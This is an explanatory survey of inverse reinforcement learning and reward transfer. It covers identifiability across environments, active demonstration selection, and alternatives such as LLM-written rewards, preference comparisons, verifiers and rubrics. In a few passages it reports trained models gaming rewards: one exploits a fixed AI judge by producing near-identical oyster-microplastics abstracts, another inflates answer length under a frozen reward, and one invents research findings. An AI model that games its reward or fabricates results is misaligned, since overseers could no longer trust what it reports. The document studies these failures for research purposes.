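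Recent methods instead restrict the reward by basing it on a learned summary of the state rather than the raw state. TraIRL, introduced in 2025, learns this summary from several training environments. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) found that this works well when only the dynamics change. On four simulated robots, agents trained on TraIRL's rewards earned 96% to 98% of the expert's score.

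TraIRL did much worse when the goal changed too. Gui and colleagues tested new combinations of familiar dynamics and goals. For example, a robot that has seen low friction with one goal and high friction with another now faces low friction with the second goal. TraIRL's scores fell to between 50% and 57%, while ConTraIRL reached 93% to 97% by learning separate summaries of the dynamics and the goal.

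It trains both summaries contrastively. Expert states with the same goal and at the same stage of the task should have similar goal summaries, even under different dynamics, while states with the same dynamics should have similar dynamics summaries, even when the goals differ. The reward measures how closely the agent's state resembles the expert's average in both summaries. Replacing the two summaries with one cut the ant's score from 93% to 27%. The separation is imperfect, since a small network could guess the goal from the dynamics summary 44% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

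In simulated care tasks, such as feeding a person or scratching an itch, ConTraIRL succeeded in 62% of attempts with new combinations of task and obstacles, compared with 31% for the next-best method.

This is a weaker kind of transfer than Ng and Russell had in mind. ConTraIRL's reward takes the dynamics as an input, so it partly describes how an expert behaves under those dynamics and not just what the expert wants. The environment also has to supply labels for the dynamics, the goal and the stage of the task. Above all, the method needs examples from the new environment. In the main tests, it was given 20% of the states from one expert run there. On HalfCheetah, its score fell from 95% to 53% with 10% of the states, and to 4% with none.

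*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes estimating the reward and the new environment's dynamics together, without demonstrations from that environment. Planning there can go wrong if either the dynamics model or the reward inferred from the old demonstrations is inaccurate. The usual approach finishes learning the reward before considering the new dynamics. With joint estimation, data on the new environment's transitions can influence how the method learns from the old demonstrations.

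## Using several environments to pin down the reward

A learner can also narrow the choice of reward by watching the expert in a second environment. Suppose the bridge closes and an observer sees the traveller take the detour once. The stored advantages explained all her earlier trips, but they predict that she will wait at the barrier, so the observer can discard them. Each environment has its own set of rewards that fit the expert's behaviour, and the true reward must be in all of these sets. This assumes that the expert wants the same thing everywhere and knows how each environment works. A traveller who had not heard about the closure would mislead the observer.

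### Two buildings with opposite buttons

The robot that moves between a kitchen and a hall shows how much a second environment can help. In building X, the red button makes it stay and the green button makes it change rooms. In building Y the buttons are swapped. With γ = 0.9, suppose an observer who has only watched an expert in building X adds these amounts to the true reward:

| | Red | Green |
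|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | +1 | +19 |
| Hall | −1 | −19 |

In building X, nobody could detect the additions. A robot that starts in the kitchen and stays there gains 1 per step from them, a discounted total of 10. If it moves to the hall and stays there, it gains 19 and then loses 0.9 × 10 = 9, for the same total of 10. Every other policy gains 10 too, because the additions are potential shaping, stored for each state and action.

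In building Y, staying in the kitchen means pressing green, which adds 19 at every step and 190 in total. Moving to the hall and staying there adds 1 − 0.9 × 190 = −170. A robot with this reward would hardly ever leave the kitchen in building Y, so we could detect the mistake from demonstrations there. Building Y has its own undetectable additions, but the only addition that is undetectable in both buildings is the same constant everywhere.

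Cao and colleagues turned this into a general method. In each environment, choosing one number v(s) for every state produces a reward that fits. If the same reward has to fit experts in two environments, the two formulas for it must agree:

λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)

There is one such equation for each state and action, so n states and k actions give n × k equations for 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments differ enough, either the equations determine the reward up to a constant or no reward fits both experts. If no reward fits both, one of the observer's assumptions must be wrong.

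They did not give an easy way to check whether two environments differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one. They put the coefficients of the unknowns into a matrix with n × k rows and 2n columns, and proved that the experts' policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

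rank = 2n − 1

The rank is the number of independent equations. It can never reach 2n, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change behaviour. The two buildings give four equations in four unknowns with a rank of 3, which is just enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Two copies of building X would give a rank of only 2.

Ordinary differences between environments can satisfy the condition. Rolland and colleagues drew 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. A pair of 10-by-10 grids also had its required rank, 199, even though the grids differed only in how often the robot slipped to a random neighbouring cell (20% of the time in one and 40% in the other).

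Amin, Singh and Jiang showed earlier that a learner who can choose suitable environments can find a state-only reward up to a constant and a scale. Cao and colleagues point out that with an entropy-regularised expert, two environments are typically enough, and they also determine the scale. Their result also holds for rewards that depend on the action, such as that of the courier who dislikes running.

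Two experts in the same environment can be enough to identify the reward if one is more patient than the other. The altered café reward from earlier fits a traveller with γ = 0.9, but a traveller with γ = 0.95 would avoid the café under it. If both travellers stop for coffee, the observer can reject that reward. Rolland and colleagues found that two experts with different discount factors are enough to identify the reward if and only if one expert would be enough to identify a state-only reward. The observer still has to know each expert's discount factor.

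### What no number of environments reveals

Some additions to a reward can't be detected in any environment. Suppose the traveller's state includes the weather, and an observer adds 5 points for every step taken in the rain. Nothing she does affects the weather, so every policy gains the same amount and her choices stay the same. Watching her in a wetter city doesn't help. The weather here is an exogenous variable, meaning that it changes independently of the agent's actions and of the rest of the state. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state contains such a variable, an observer can't identify the reward up to a constant, however many experts there are to watch. The colour of the chessboard robot's square is another example, because it alternates whatever the robot does.

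This ambiguity is harmless as long as nobody can control the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore asked the less demanding question of when every reward that fits experts in two environments also gives an optimal policy in a third. They answered it with another comparison of ranks, which shows that the reward transfers if watching an expert in the third environment would provide no further information about it.

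They tested this on a grid where the wind pushes the robot, with 400 states once the wind direction is included. They could not identify the reward, even with many experts. But after watching experts under four different distributions of wind, they could compute the best policy for any other distribution. They suspect that the number of distributions needed depends on how many directions the wind can blow in.

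A model of company investment gave a similar result. Its state combines the firm's capital with a productivity level that the firm can't influence. Two experts gave a rank of 552, below the required 799, yet the inferred reward worked in a third environment where the shocks to productivity were at least 15 times as large. The researchers could also identify the reward exactly, including its additive constant, by assuming that it was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, because adding a constant would break that form.

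### Environments that differ too little

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly. With a limited number of demonstrations, two environments can satisfy the condition and still provide almost no information about the reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two states and two actions, which we can again picture as a robot with a kitchen, a hall and two buttons. The expert receives a reward of 1 for each step in the kitchen and 0 for each step in the hall, with γ = 0.9.

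In one environment, the robot has a 75% chance of being in the hall next, whichever button it presses. In the other, that chance is 25%, except that pressing red in the hall raises it by a small amount β. If β were zero, the buttons would do nothing in either environment, and the expert would press them at random regardless of what it wanted. The rank condition holds for any β above zero.

If β is one percentage point, the expert in the second environment presses red in the hall about 49.8% of the time. An expert with the opposite reward, −1 for each step in the kitchen, would press it about 50.2% of the time. The observer would need to record roughly 50,000 choices in the hall for this gap to reach two standard errors.

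With less data, an inference method could easily return the negated reward, which fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. In a third environment, the choice of button in one room fully determines where the robot goes next. A planner with the negated reward tries to avoid the kitchen in this environment, and its suboptimality is about 4.81, compared with a value of 10 for spending every step in the kitchen.

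The paper proposes replacing the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how different two environments are. Each possible change to the reward can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for every state-action pair. The changes that are undetectable in one environment form a flat slice of this space through the origin. The slices for any two environments share at least one line, because adding a constant to the reward is undetectable in both. Principal angles, ordered from smallest to largest, measure how far the two slices tilt from each other. The smallest is always zero because of the shared line, so the second is the informative one.

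The rank condition requires only that this angle be above zero. The angle is about 84° for the two buildings with opposite buttons and about 0.4° for the pair of environments with β = 0.01.

Limited data thicken each slice, because rewards that fit almost as well as the true one can no longer be excluded. Two thick slices that cross at a wide angle overlap only in a small region around the true reward. If they are nearly parallel, the overlap is long, and a reward at its far end can be nothing like the true one. The paper proves that if each expert's suboptimality under the inferred reward is at most ε̂, then the suboptimality from using that reward in any environment is at most

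ε̂ / (ησ · sin²(θ₂/2))

where θ₂ is the second principal angle, and η and σ depend on the model of the expert and on the problem. With the other terms equal, this limit is tens of thousands of times higher at 0.4° than at 84°.

The formula is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for deciding how many demonstrations to collect, because the constants can be enormous. For an entropy-regularised expert with λ = 1, rewards no larger than 1 and γ = 0.9, one of the factors is e²⁰, or about 500 million. The paper describes its results as sufficient conditions for the worst case.

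An experiment on a windy grid agreed with the theory. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. The researchers varied the wind's strength and the number of demonstrations, which ranged from 1,000 to a million. Stronger winds made the two environments more different and increased the angle. The inferred reward was then closer to the true one, and it worked better in a south wind and on a calm grid with the actions rearranged.

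The paper also considers a reward learned in a single environment, which transfers with little error if the largest principal angle between that environment and the new one is small. The limit on this error grows with the square of the distance between the most different rewards the learner allows. This fits Skalse and Abate's proof that a tiny change in the dynamics can reverse the best choice, since their examples need extreme rewards. Demonstrations should therefore come from environments that differ widely from one another, or from a single environment very similar to the one where the robot will work.

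### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

A designer who knows the dynamics of the available environments can compare them before collecting any demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this comparison to choose the environment for the expert's next demonstration. This is useful when environments are easy to change but demonstrations are hard to collect. A robotics lab, for example, can easily change an object's weight or friction, but it needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

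The method begins with a warm-up phase that collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn until they give a rough estimate of the reward. The second phase repeats three steps.

1. For each environment, calculate how much the expert's behaviour there would vary with each possible change in the reward.
2. Compare this with what the demonstrations so far have already settled.
3. Ask for the next demonstration where it would reveal the most, and update the estimate.

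After the warm-up, the worst suboptimality across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent features of the reward the environments can reveal, not on the number of environments. Taking the environments in turn has no such guarantee. If one of 100 environments is informative and the rest are redundant, 99% of the demonstrations go to the redundant ones.

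For an environment outside the available set, the limit on suboptimality has a second term for the parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. More demonstrations in those environments cannot reduce it. Suppose every maze in the set has a locked cellar. A reward of +5 for being in the cellar then fits any number of demonstrations as well as a reward of −5 does. If the new maze has an open cellar, a planner may head for it or avoid it, depending on which reward the learner inferred. The size of the term depends on how much the cellar matters in the new maze and on the square of the largest reward the learner allows. The only remedy is to add a maze with an open cellar to the set.

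The experiments tested the method on random problems with 20 states and five actions. Each set contained ten environments, and each method had 100 demonstrations from a simulated expert. When all ten environments revealed the same things about the reward, the source of the demonstrations made no difference, and copying the expert worked about as well as inferring a reward. As the environments became more varied, methods that used only one of them stopped improving, even with more demonstrations. Active selection helped most when the environments varied unevenly. It then mostly chose environments from which a reward transferred well to most of the others, plus the one least like the rest.

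The next table shows the worst-case suboptimality, multiplied by 100, of the learned rewards and policies in 1,000 environments outside the training set. Lower is better. In an "evenly varied" set, rewards transfer poorly between every pair of environments. In an "unevenly varied" set, some pairs are much more alike than others.

| Method | Training environments used | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
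|---|---|---|---|
| Active selection without warm-up | Several | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection with warm-up | Several | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Buening and colleagues' earlier selection method | Several | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | Several | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| RIME, which trains one robust policy by imitation | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behaviour cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
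| GAIL | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |

With a single environment, the reward inferred by IRL did worse than the policy copied by behaviour cloning in both kinds of set, by margins many times larger than the standard errors. This result goes against the usual case for inferring rewards.

The ambiguity explains how this can happen. Behaviour cloning is equivalent to choosing the reward that fits the data and makes a planner reproduce the old policy. An IRL method chooses a different reward, which may be worse if both fit the data equally well. The table reports only the worst result across the unseen environments, so single-environment IRL might look better on average.

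RIME infers no reward, but in the evenly varied set it did far better than either IRL or behaviour cloning from a single environment, so seeing several environments mattered more there than inferring a reward. In the unevenly varied set, a reward learned from every environment in turn was barely better than a policy cloned in one (19.59 against 20.01). Performance improved clearly only when the learner also chose its environments well.

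The other test used sets of 100 random mazes, each with 49 states and three goals of different value. Without a warm-up, active selection did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The version with a warm-up, which the theory requires, caught up after about 60. The researchers suspect that the required warm-up is longer than necessary.

The method often selected unsolvable mazes for the demonstrations. When walls block all three goals but leave the rest of the maze open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach have the same reward. A solvable maze would show this less clearly because the expert would head for a goal.

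The problems are small, and the learner knows the dynamics exactly and has the right model of the expert. The method also has to find a best policy for every environment each time it revises the reward, which would take a lot of computation for a realistic robot. Its comparison of one environment with several is still a fair test of the theory, because the conditions were so favourable to IRL.

### Limited data and limited coverage

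A designer often has expert demonstrations from one environment and plenty of data from a new one, but no expert demonstrations in the new one. For example, a hospital might have records of how specialists treated one group of patients, but only ordinary records for another group that responds differently to treatment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* examines how mistakes in the inferred reward affect the policy for the new environment.

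The learner may have misjudged the dynamics of the old environment or solved the equations for the reward only approximately. The joint estimation described earlier cancels most of the effect of a small approximation error, but it does not correct for misjudged dynamics.

The researchers tested this in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight combinations of treatments. They used 2,500 expert episodes from the original dynamics and 25,000 other episodes from altered dynamics. In one setting, the joint method reduced the mean squared error in estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the resulting treatment policy hardly improved. Its suboptimality fell from 0.171 to 0.168. In two other settings, suboptimality fell by about 4% and 1%. Most of the errors that the method removed were therefore too small, or in the wrong states, to change the choice of treatment.

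The joint method also leaves the ambiguity in the reward unresolved. It assumes that the reward for giving no treatment is known in every state, as economists assume for their anchor action. If that assumption is wrong, the learned reward contains a shaping error, which may lead to bad treatment under new dynamics no matter how many records the hospital has. The guarantee also requires the expert's data to cover the situations that the best policy would encounter in the new environment. This can be hard to satisfy when the experts are skilled, because they avoid many of the situations a learner needs to know about.

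In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) try to fill such gaps with other people's behaviour. They consider many agents who act in the same environment but want different things, such as commuters who differ in how much they mind slow, expensive or crowded trains. When a line closes, some commuters will have to use stations where nobody has observed them before. If people's choices vary along only a few underlying dimensions, the method can learn those dimensions from everyone's trips, estimate each commuter's position on them from her own, and predict what she will do at an unfamiliar station.

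For this to work, the people who visit a station have to differ in each of the underlying preferences. If only commuters who ignore the price use the station, we can't learn from their choices how price would affect anyone else there, no matter how many trips they make. Tran and colleagues checked this by deleting data. Removing the agents who were most informative about one underlying preference raised the error for that preference more than removing the same number of other observations did.

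The researchers tested transfer in a simulated recommender system whose users tire of a topic when they see too much of it. They increasingly withheld each user's favourite genre, which pushed users into states where they had rarely been observed. Behaviour cloning was competitive before this change but got worse as the change grew. Two methods that learned each user's reward separately lost about 17 percentage points of return for each extra 10% of time spent in states new to that user. The pooled method showed no detectable loss.

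The simulation favoured the method because the users' preferences varied along only four hidden dimensions. Pooling people in one environment also doesn't resolve the shaping ambiguity, so Tran and colleagues assume that each user's average reward in every state, under some fixed way of choosing actions, is already known. Their method helps when data are scarce, but it would still need that assumption, or a second environment, to make the reward transferable. It saves computation by inferring a reward for each underlying dimension instead of each person. With 128 users or other tasks, it was four to 13 times faster than a comparable method that handled them separately.

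### Predictions that do not need the exact reward

An observer who can't identify the reward may still be able to make some predictions with confidence. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues worked out which predictions about a changed environment are the same under every reward that fits the data (*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, 2021). Economists call rewards payoffs, and they often have to rely on assumptions to choose among those that fit the data.

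One of their results applies to the closed bridge. If a change removes an action and the remaining actions lead to the same places as before, every reward that fits gives the same prediction. Deleting "try the bridge" from the planner's options leaves only the detour, so even a planner with the stored advantages takes it. The result doesn't apply when the bridge is open but unreliable, because the action is still available and its outcome has changed.

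Their main numerical example is a firm that decides each period whether to be in business. Entering costs 9, leaving brings in a scrap value of 10, and staying in business has a fixed cost of 5.5. The firm's variable profit depends on whether demand is high, medium or low. An economist can observe the variable profit and the firm's decisions but usually not the entry cost, scrap value or fixed cost, so the standard practice is to assume that one of these three is zero.

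If the economist sets the scrap value to zero, the entry cost that fits the data is −0.5, which would mean the firm receives money for entering. Setting the fixed cost to zero instead gives an entry cost of 113.5 and a scrap value of 120. All three sets of numbers predict the same behaviour. They differ by potential shaping, with a potential of 10 or −110 for being in business.

The table shows the predicted probability that a firm outside the market will enter when demand is low.

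| Change | True payoffs | Scrap value assumed zero | Fixed cost assumed zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Subsidy of 0.9 for entering | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Subsidy of 10% of the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Next period's demand no longer depends on this period's | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The true entry cost is 9, so a 10% subsidy is the same as a fixed subsidy of 0.9. The economist can predict the effect of the fixed subsidy without knowing the entry cost, because it adds the same known amount to any payoffs that fit the data. The effect of the percentage subsidy depends on the cost. If the economist believes the cost is −0.5, they will calculate that a 10% reduction takes money away from the firm, and will predict an effect in the wrong direction.

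In the last row, the dynamics change. Such changes generally leave predictions ambiguous, as the work on IRL would suggest, but this one doesn't because the firm doesn't influence demand and the economist knows the profit at each level of demand. Predictions would usually be ambiguous if the change affected the results of the firm's own decisions.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same division in data on American farmland. They estimated farmers' costs of switching land into and out of crops in two ways. The first assumed that leaving land out of crops had no switching cost, an assumption the data rejected. The second avoided that assumption by using land sale prices. Both versions predicted the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted opposite responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, such as from a fertiliser tax.

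## Other ways to avoid writing a reward by hand

The difficulty of writing rewards by hand supports IRL only if demonstrations work better than the other alternatives. People can also describe a task in words, say which of two results they prefer, or write a test for success. Each option gives the designer something different to reuse when the environment changes.

| Method | What people supply | What training produces | Main cost | What carries over to a new environment |
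|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward code from a language model | A task description, a simulator and a success score | A readable reward and a policy | Many training runs | The description and the score |
| Comparisons | Choices between pairs of results | A reward model and a policy | Judges' time | The reward model, for behaviour like that already judged |
| Automatic check | A program that tests for success | A policy | Building and securing the check | The check, where the same standard applies |
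| Written rubric | Criteria in words | A policy | Experts' time | The criteria |
| Large imitation policy | Demonstrations labelled with instructions | A policy | Demonstrations in many settings | The policy itself |
| IRL | Demonstrations | A reward and usually a policy | Demonstrations and repeated planning | The reward, if the data and assumptions identify it |

### Rewards written by language models

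A language model that can write code can write a reward function. Most later work starts from *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, but no existing reward, and then repeats three steps.

1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. A reinforcement learning program trains an agent on each candidate, and a success score rates the agents.
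3. GPT-4 receives the best candidate, with a summary of how the success score and each part of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

For each task, the researchers ran five searches of five rounds each, trying 400 candidate rewards in total. Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a normalised scale. The human rewards had an advantage because the learning algorithm's settings had been chosen to suit them.

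Ma and colleagues also started some Eureka searches from a human-written reward. The resulting rewards beat both the human-written ones and those Eureka had found unaided, even when the human-written ones were poor. The researchers suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are worse at combining them into a reward.

Later systems search more efficiently. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the candidate rewards in a tree and uses a search method from game-playing programs to choose which ones to develop. *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model three roles: trying unusual rewards, repairing good ones cautiously, and combining the best. It also keeps the five best rewards so far, whereas Eureka builds on the best of the previous round even if an earlier round produced a better one.

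Chang and colleagues compared these systems on six tasks, using the same language model and search budget. In the next table, a score of 0 matches an agent trained on a sparse reward, and a score of 1 matches an agent trained on the human reward.

| Source of the reward | Average over six tasks | Average without the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
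| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R²E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

R²E did best on all six tasks, but more than half of its average comes from the cabinet-opening task, where the human reward barely worked. Eureka scored below the human reward on two tasks.

All of these systems need a success score, which limits how much work they save. The score is the true reward, and the code that the language model writes is mostly shaping to help an agent learn to score well. For spinning a pen, counting the spins is enough. For driving, the score would have to weigh comfort against speed and safety, which designers find hard. Ma and colleagues recognise that a suitable score may not exist, and they also let people describe in words what the agent should do differently. They used this feedback to teach a simulated humanoid to run. It ran a little more slowly than one trained on Eureka's original reward, but most of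 the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred it.

The search also takes a lot of computation, since every candidate needs a full training run. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) proposes a method that needs less computation, in which a language model revises its work after a single trial, but predicts that it will perform less well on tasks that benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning.

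Reward code is easy to read and rerun, but it may suit only the simulator it was developed in. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that learned to walk in simulation with a Eureka reward but did not move forwards at all on real hardware. DrEureka, a successor, gives the language model a safety instruction and varies the simulator's physics during training. With DrEureka's reward alone, the real robot walked at 1.21 metres per second, and varying the physics raised this to 1.83. A human-designed version reached 1.32. This tested whether the policy transferred, rather than the reward, but it shows that policy transfer can depend heavily on the training reward.

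*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores separate parts of a reward for reuse, and reports scores 25.2% above earlier systems on locomotion and 6.6% above on manipulation. It reuses these parts between rounds of search on one task, though a library of parts could also help in a new environment.

*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that the description of a task in words is what transfers between settings. A phrase such as "efficient collaboration" applies in a warehouse, in a kitchen or on a construction site, and a language model can write a different reward for each. This reverses Ng and Russell's claim, because the reward is now specific to one setting and derived from a more general description.

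The instruction "Get to the town quickly" stays valid when the bridge closes, but it doesn't specify how much extra time the traveller would accept to avoid a toll. A short instruction is portable partly because it omits such details, which the language model then has to guess. A reward function makes them explicit, so a designer can check whether they are right.

### Comparisons between results

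A person who can't do a somersault can often tell which of two attempts is better. Comparison-based methods show people pairs of video clips or written answers and train a reward model to predict their choices. The usual formula is the same as for an entropy-regularised expert with λ = 1:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

where r is the reward model's score for the whole clip or answer. Developers of language models use the method widely, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shorter version that adjusts the policy to fit the comparisons without training a separate reward model.

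Comparisons can include behaviour that no competent expert would demonstrate. In the closed-bridge example, the stored advantages fit all the traveller's earlier trips but kept her at the bridge. Anyone shown a clip of ten failed attempts to cross and a clip of a trip by the detour would prefer the detour, and that one comparison would reveal the error. However, someone still has to think of the closure and produce both clips.

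Collecting preferences is often slow and expensive, as *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) notes. People are also sometimes noisy, lazy or inconsistent, according to *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024), so a reward model has to smooth out their answers.

Even in the same environment, a designer may need new comparisons to improve an existing agent or train a new one, because a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) explains that an improving policy can produce outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. McKinney and colleagues' experiments had a similar problem with new agents, which behaved worse than anything the reward model had learned to judge.

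### Automatic checks and written rubrics

If a program can test the result, the designer can use a sparse reward for passing the test, and nobody needs to compare or demonstrate anything. Mathewson describes a similar reward for a famous Go program, which received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other move. Even this reward took some design. The ordinary rules don't settle the winner in a few rare positions, so the developers needed a more exact version of them.

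A good check is very portable. A proof checker needs no changes for a new theorem, and it can accept a proof that no person could have written. Tests for a program are less portable because they apply only to programs meant to do the same job. A sparse reward can also make training much slower. Mathewson reports that an agent for the video game Dota learned about ten times more slowly when its only reward was for winning or losing.

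For tasks such as medical advice or essay writing, developers can write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a language model score each answer against it. A rubric is still a reward written by hand, but in words instead of numbers. Bou and colleagues say that effective rubrics are hard to design and often need an expert, and that the scores can become easy to exploit once a model trains on them.

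One of their experiments, which involved no rubric, shows how badly a fixed judge can fail. They trained a model to write research abstracts, then asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick out the real abstract from pairs containing one real and one generated. They told the judge that the real abstracts were biomedical. The model fooled the judge more and more often, but by the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters.

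Demonstrations can also supplement automatic checks. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines checks that test whether an answer is correct with a classifier that learns to recognise human work. The classifier can pick up qualities that nobody specified in advance.

### Robot policies that follow instructions

Large robot policies challenge Ng and Russell's claim in a different way, because their developers may use no reward at all. A generalist robot policy is a single model that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. *RoboCasa365* (2026), a simulator for training such models, stores each demonstration as an instruction, images from three cameras, the positions of the robot's parts, and the robot's actions. Models such as π0.5 start from a network that already relates images to text, then learn to output actions.

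This is behaviour cloning on a large scale. Unlike the commuter's clone, a policy trained on people coping with different obstacles in many kitchens may be able to act sensibly in a new kitchen without replanning. An instruction such as "Put the mug in the sink" is also shorter than most reward functions, and it makes sense in any kitchen. For familiar kinds of task, a broad policy and an instruction may therefore be more useful to carry over than a reward.

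The policy's knowledge still has gaps. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that generalist robot policies are usually more sensitive to camera viewpoint and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting or background. Moving the camera doesn't change the task or the dynamics, so a reward based on the positions of the mug and the sink would stay correct, though the robot would still have to work out those positions from the new view.

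The instruction also doesn't measure success. If the policy keeps dropping mugs in a new kitchen, its owner can collect more demonstrations there or give the robot a reward so it can improve through practice. The reward is more useful when the new kitchen requires movements that nobody has demonstrated.

### Inferring rewards for language models

Developers normally use demonstrations to train a language model by supervised fine-tuning, a form of behaviour cloning that makes the model more likely to reproduce an expert's text. IRL is also meant to make the expert's answers likely, but *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that it requires the policy to be the best one for some reward.

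In theory, the difference between imitation and IRL can be small. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to one form of IRL and implies a reward for each token (a word or part of a word). The large differences in practice come from letting the model work out its own answers and then rewarding the results.

Cai et al. and Bou et al. both did this with a contest like GAIL's, in which a language model judges whether an answer is the expert's. The expert data contain final answers but no reasoning. The next table shows the share of new problems answered correctly. The last column shows results for models trained directly on an automatic check, which the IRL method did not use.

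| Task | Plain imitation | IRL | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers (Bou and colleagues) | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Writing code to reach a target number (Bou and colleagues) | 44.9% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Finding a molecule's formula (Bou and colleagues) | 94.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% |
| Making 24 from four numbers (Cai and colleagues) | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General mathematics (Cai and colleagues) | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

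Imitation fails at multiplication because it trains the model to give the product immediately. With IRL, the model can do the calculation in steps, and the judge scores only the final number. Imitation did best on the chemistry task, perhaps because working through the steps matters less there. The check did worst on that task, probably because a model learns nothing from it when every attempt at a problem is wrong, while the judge may still rate some attempts higher than others.

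Bou and colleagues trained their IRL models for longer than the models that used the check, and some tasks needed a judge much larger than the model it was training. Their results therefore don't show that IRL would perform better with equal computation.

Both teams also tried tasks with no correctness check. In Cai and colleagues' poetry test, GPT-5 chose the IRL model's poem over the expert's 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for plain imitation. Bou and colleagues' model wrote abstracts for medical research grants from their titles alone. Scientists shown a real and a generated abstract mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. For three leading commercial models, the rate was 21% to 37%.

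This measures how closely the abstracts resemble real ones, not whether the proposed research is good. Some of the generated abstracts cited preliminary findings, which the model must have invented because it had only a title to work from.

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, tested whether IRL adds anything after imitation. They inferred a reward from eight features of an answer, including its helpfulness, harmlessness and length. Another language model compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. The model trained only by imitation, on 4,000 demonstrations, won 79.0% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Adding DPO raised this to 82.0%, and adding IRL instead raised it to 85.8%. IRL without imitation reached only 72.1%. The demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, not from people as the paper's title suggests.

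Their method normally keeps updating the reward during training. When they froze it, the win rate after imitation fell to 58.1%. The frozen reward favoured long answers, and the average length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. They could trace this to the reward because it was a readable formula with a positive weight on length. When they removed the length feature, the win rate reached 83.7% even with a frozen reward. An inferred reward can therefore be safe to reuse as the policy changes, but the designer may first have to find and remove its loopholes.

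None of these experiments tests reward transfer in Ng and Russell's sense, because the dynamics don't change between tasks. When a language model writes text, its only action is to add the next token, which has the same effect in every task. A portable reward would matter more for a model that operates websites or other software, where an update can change what a click does.

### When demonstrations are the better source

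Demonstrations are most useful when people can do a task well but can't state its aim or easily judge it by watching. For example, a nurse may find a vein partly by feel, and videos of two attempts would not show how hard the nurse pressed. Sensors on the nurse's gloves could record that pressure during ordinary work, which would give a learner information missing from both written rules and comparisons of videos.

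Demonstrations may also already exist. Cai and colleagues give the example of highly rated answers on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Thousands of real grant abstracts are available too, whereas asking scientists to compare generated ones takes up their time. But if good work is easy to recognise, as Bou and colleagues say of many scientific tasks, comparisons are a realistic alternative, and the choice depends mostly on which data are easier to get.

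The case for demonstrations is weak where experts are scarce. Ma and colleagues object that IRL needs expensive data that may not exist. Some methods need even more. Bou and colleagues point out that *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires the expert's reasoning as well as the answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) instead learns from several imperfect demonstrators, which makes data easier to find, but it warns that the inferred reward can inherit their systematic errors.

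Some tasks are difficult or impossible to demonstrate. Ma and colleagues used Eureka to train a simulated robot hand to spin a pen rapidly. A person would find it very hard to demonstrate this by controlling the hand's joints, but Eureka needed only a simulator and a way to score the spinning.

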